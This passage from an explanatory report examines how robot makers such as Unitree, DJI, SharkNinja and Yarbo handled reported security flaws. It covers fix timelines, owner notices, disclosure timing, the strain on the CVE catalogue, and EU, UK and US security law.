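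Makers also have to deal with reports written by AI tools. A mower company with two security engineers could easily miss a real flaw among fifty invented ones. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reported flaws) into public and private parts after receiving a large number of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Under its bounty guidelines, DJI suspends a researcher for 90 days after three rejected reports of certain kinds.

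To confirm a report, an engineer repeats the test on the same model and firmware, then tries the maker's other models. The maker should also search its logs for earlier misuse. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes most of the suspicious activity around the company's Romo vacuums to researchers' tests and reports no evidence that data was misused. Only DJI has those logs, so nobody outside the company can check these claims.

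### Limiting the harm, then fixing the firmware

A maker should start with whatever it can change on its own servers. Yarbo switched off its remote-support channel within a day of Makris's report, long before the new firmware was ready. This stopgap also meant that Yarbo's staff could no longer diagnose customers' machines remotely.

The maker then has to check that the repair works everywhere. According to Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, DJI replied to Sammy Azdoufal's report on the Romo within 24 hours, but the gap was not definitely closed until 11 February 2026. DJI announced the fix too early, which it could have avoided by asking Azdoufal to repeat his test first.

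Firmware fixes take longer than cloud fixes because engineers have to test them on real robots. Unitree released its firmware fix for UniBLEed, a set of flaws in its G1 humanoid, weeks after its cloud fix.

### Telling owners and publishing the repair

A notice to owners should name each affected model, the version that fixes the flaw, and what to do until that version arrives. Even a small error in the notice can mislead owners. In September 2026, CISA told owners of two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October, it corrected the numbers to 1.4.6 or later for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro (日本時事新聞, *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正*, 2026). Under the first notice, an X10 Pro running version 3.0 would have wrongly appeared safe, and a C20 owner might have waited for an update that did not exist.

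The Hacker News looked for a patched version number for G1 EDU owners on 28 August and found none. Yarbo did better, naming a version for both the robot and the app in its second progress report.

An organisation that runs robots also needs its own address for security warnings and someone to read them. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that before he published UniPwn, he had tried to alert Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Unitree robot dog, and that they ignored him.

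Once a fix is available, the maker should publish an advisory that gives the class of flaw, the affected and fixed versions, and the dates, and credits the finder. The maker should keep the advisory online, because someone who buys the robot second-hand may need it years later.

### Counting the machines that have updated

A maker can publish a patch without knowing how many robots have installed it. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robots, 7,000 connect during a given month, and 6,300 of those run the fixed firmware. The company could truthfully report that 90% of connected robots have the fix, though it knows this of only 63% of the robots it has sold. The 3,000 that did not connect may be broken, or in storage until their owners use them again.

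Updates also slow down over time as the attentive owners finish. If a fifth of the remaining robots update each week, the share still open after *n* weeks is

$$0.8^n$$

which is 41% after four weeks and 11% after ten. A maker can deal with the stragglers by having its server accept only update requests from old firmware. The owner then can't steer the robot remotely until it has updated, which is annoying but reasonable for a machine with blades. None of the makers in the table below has published a count of updated machines over time. The nearest thing is Yarbo's figure of 1,000 robots in May.

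### What separated fast responses from slow ones

| Maker | Reported | Repair | Treatment of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, 2025 | May | Promised on 29 September; recent updates still lacked it on 7 October | Stopped replying in July |
| Unitree, 2026 | May | Cloud by 6 August, firmware on 1 September | Paid $5,000 for two flaws |
| DJI, 2026 | February | Main flaw by 11 February, a camera PIN flaw by late February | Replied within a day; $30,000 bounty |
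| SharkNinja, 2026 | By March | 20 July, a week after publication | Acknowledged the report |
| Yarbo, 2026 | Before 7 May | First measures by 8 May, ownership checks later | Later called its own first response inadequate |
| Hypershell, 2026 | By March | None known | Declined to take reports |

Unitree's handling of reports changed the most. In 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre gave up on the company after two months of correspondence and published UniPwn. A year later Olivier Laflamme, who found UniBLEed, called working with Unitree close to ideal, according to Paganini. Unitree paid him $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the one over the local network, and Modern Robotics puts his total bounties at $6,700. That is about a third of the robot's $20,000 price for roughly three months of work, so the money alone is unlikely to have attracted him.

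DJI also handled an earlier report badly. In 2017 Finisterre reported that the company had left private keys in public code, and DJI offered him $30,000. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him*, more than 130 emails followed, and DJI made a veiled threat under the US law against computer break-ins and proposed a confidentiality agreement that four lawyers called extremely risky. Finisterre turned down the money. In 2026 DJI paid the same sum to an unnamed researcher, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email. It is unclear which discovery the payment was for. DJI rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it maintains that it had already found the main Romo flaw.

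Yarbo planned to keep remote access for its staff but dropped the plan within three days. On Saturday, 9 May, its spokespeople were still telling The Verge (2026) that removing the access completely would make safety and service problems harder to solve. By Monday, the company had made it optional. Malwarebytes praised Yarbo's openness the same day but criticised it for offering no way to opt out, an objection the new policy largely resolves.

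Server fixes were usually faster than firmware fixes, but SharkNinja took at least three and a half months to make a change to its cloud. Publicity seems to explain more of the difference in speed. SharkNinja and Yarbo both acted within a week of publication, though SharkNinja may already have scheduled its fix. Unitree probably improved because it had a working channel for reports and someone in charge of it.

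A maker's nationality explains less. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a pattern of East Asian makers ignoring or declining reports from abroad, sometimes because of internal policies or local regulations. Hypershell fits that description, as did Unitree in 2025, but DJI does not, nor did Unitree in 2026, and SharkNinja is an American company. Six cases are too few to separate these causes.

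### Whether to publish the details

Researchers who publish a flaw before it is patched argue that keeping it secret protects the maker more than its customers. Owners who know about the flaw can unplug the robot, and a company that ignored private emails may respond to press coverage. The opposing argument is that publication also informs attackers, who can now use AI agents to turn a description into a working attack for a few dollars, perhaps before most owners have heard about the flaw.

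Much depends on whether publication speeds up the repair. Let *a* be the daily chance that someone attacks a secret flaw and *b* the higher daily chance once it is public. If a secret flaw would stay open for $t_s$ days and a published one for $t_p$ days, then for small chances publication lowers the total risk when

$$b \, t_p < a \, t_s$$

Suppose SharkNinja would have taken another 120 days to fix the flaw without publicity, instead of the 7 it took. Publishing would then have reduced the risk unless it made an attack more than 17 times as likely on any given day. But if new firmware would take 90 days either way, publication increases the risk for every owner who doesn't act on the warning. AI agents raise the daily chance of an attack after publication (*b*), which favours waiting. They also raise the chance before publication (*a*), because another agent may find the same flaw independently,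 so keeping a flaw secret for a long time is more dangerous than it used to be.

Researchers can also publish in parts, naming the affected models, the class of flaw and a way to reduce the danger while holding back the working attack. The Verge did something similar in February with a Romo flaw that had not yet been fixed. Holding back the attack helps less when the fix is a firmware update, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to find what changed. A flaw that exists only on a server is easier to handle, because the attack no longer works once the maker has repaired it.

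Warnings and patches can be mistimed even when everyone means well. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, warned owners on 20 July, the day SharkNinja fixed the flaw. Some readers may have unplugged a vacuum that was already safe, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with having a camera exposed to attackers.

Makers' and governments' rules also affect the choice. Boston Dynamics requires researchers to stay silent until it can confirm a complete fix. China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, require makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and restrict early publication, so the state may learn of a flaw months before customers do. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the law DJI invoked in 2017, but companies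 can still sue.

A fixed disclosure deadline of about 90 days seems the best default, with a shorter one if criminals are already using the flaw and a modest extension if the maker is visibly working on a firmware fix. If the maker refuses all reports, as Hypershell did, the researcher has no reason to wait. Owners should then at least be told which models are affected and what precautions to take.

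### The strain on the CVE system

The public catalogue of flaws was under strain before AI agents became good at finding them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point to the backlog at NIST in 2024 and to April 2025, when the catalogue nearly lost its US government funding. That led to a new foundation meant to secure the catalogue's future. A decentralised European alternative, GCVE, followed in January 2026.

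Their own results suggest how much worse this could get. An agent that kept up their pace of 38 flaws in about 7 hours for a whole year would produce

$$\frac{8{,}760}{7} \times 38 \approx 47{,}600$$

reports, more than the roughly 40,000 entries the whole catalogue gained in 2024. No agent could really do this, because somebody would have to supply a new robot every two hours or so and check the findings. But a few hundred people with agents and a modest budget could together come close.

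The team requested no CVE numbers because it believed the system mainly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products fixed. The public record partly supports this view. UniPwn had several CVE numbers, but Unitree's updates still lacked a fix weeks later. Yarbo acted after a journalist lay down in front of its mower.

The numbers also help owners, which is the stronger reason to request them. A hospital can search the catalogue for its robots, or have a scanner do so automatically. An entry can also include advice, as the one for Unitree's Go1 does, according to Axios. Others include a warning that an obvious fix is not enough, as NIST's page on Yarbo's missing ownership check does. Hypershell's customers have no such page and are unlikely to hear about the flaws from the company.

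The backlog is also a weaker reason than it appears. NIST's delays affected the scores and product lists it adds after an entry has a number, and people can still learn about a flaw from an entry without a score. Researchers don't need the maker's cooperation to get a number, either. An outside group filed the NVD entry on Unitree's firmware protection, and VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a numbering body whose scope includes robots. The team could have requested numbers for only the most serious flaws.

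### Security law in the EU, the UK and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these laws. Wherever the maker is based, it covers almost any product with software that can connect to a device or network, including vacuums, toys, mowers, humanoids and factory arms. It excludes military products and aircraft with an EU aviation safety certificate, which most small consumer drones do not have.

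The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence of malicious use, so a researcher's test isn't enough. The intrusions into Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 would have qualified, but the Romo and Shark flaws probably would not.

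The product duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access, run a disclosure policy and supply free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. The Act also covers cloud services that the maker designed and that the product needs to function, which is an advance because the worst failures happened in those services.

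DJI says the Romo already had three certificates: one for the European consumer standard ETSI EN 303 645, one for EU radio-equipment rules and one from the US testing company UL Solutions. DJI's server still gave one customer access to everyone's vacuum. DroneXL reasonably asks what the certificates certify. A buyer should ask whether the tester attacked the cloud service with two separate customer accounts.

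The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with physical danger from machines such as factory arms, warehouse carts and robotic mowers. It requires that a connection or a tampered program not lead to a hazardous situation, and that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. It excludes aircraft, machines built specially for the military or police, and most household appliances, so it generally doesn't cover robot vacuums.

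In the UK, rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have applied to consumer products since 29 April 2024. Makers may not use universal default passwords, must publish a contact for security reports, and must state how long they will supply updates. They must also acknowledge reports, so a company selling to UK consumers would appear to break the rules if it turned all reports away. The rules don't cover robots sold only to businesses, and none of the three requires a server to check who owns a robot.

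The United States has no general law of this kind. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 sets standards for devices that federal agencies buy and, as Malwarebytes notes, does not apply to Yarbo directly. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security, including a password that is unique to each device or that the user must change. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. The FCC's restrictions on foreign robots are based on where a machine is made and do not cover login security.

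| Law | Robots covered | Applies from | Machines sold before that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Nearly all connected robots | 11 September 2026 | Covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product duties | The same | 11 December 2027 | Only if someone substantially modifies them later |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Arms, carts, mowers | 20 January 2027 | The older Machinery Directive applies |
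| UK consumer product rules | Home robots | 29 April 2024 | Not covered |
| California's device law | Connected robots sold in the state | 1 January 2020 | Not covered |

The dates and filing rules in these laws can change. A correction moved the Machinery Regulation's date from 14 to 20 January 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which would change where makers file them. Makers should check the current consolidated text before planning around these dates.

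Two standards help with industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots and their work cells, added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It does not cover consumer, military or flying robots. IEC 62443 is a series on the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for the maker's development process, components and the operator's security programme. Neither standard is law in itself, but a customer can write both into a contract and ask for the test report.

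### Machines already sold, and makers that close

The new product duties will help little with robots that people already own. If criminals exploit a flaw in a mower sold in 2025, the Cyber Resilience Act requires its maker to report this but not to supply a fix. The duty to supply fixes depends on when each unit was sold, not on the model, so the owners of two identical mowers, one sold in November 2027 and one in January 2028, can have different rights to updates. Other laws fill part of the gap. EU product safety rules let authorities order a recall of dangerous consumer products, and under a new EU liability directive, a company can have to pay for injuries caused by a missing security update if the product was sold after 9 December 2026.

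When a maker closes, there may be nobody left to carry out these duties. From December 2027, a maker that is about to close will have to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but nobody will have to take over the updates. The robots may stop working when the servers shut down, or keep working with flaws that nobody will fix. If a liquidator sells the servers, the buyer may be able to command the robots and may get any maps and recordings the company kept.

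Before buying robots, an operator can prepare for the possibility that the maker stops supporting them. The contract can require the maker to leave its source code and update-signing keys with a trustee, to be released if the company fails, and to provide a mode in which the robots work without its cloud. Without such terms, the owner of an abandoned fleet can move the robots to an isolated network and switch off their radios, if they still work that way. A robot that depends on an unmaintained server and carries a camera or a blade belongs in storage or recycling, after the owner erases its stored passwords and maps.
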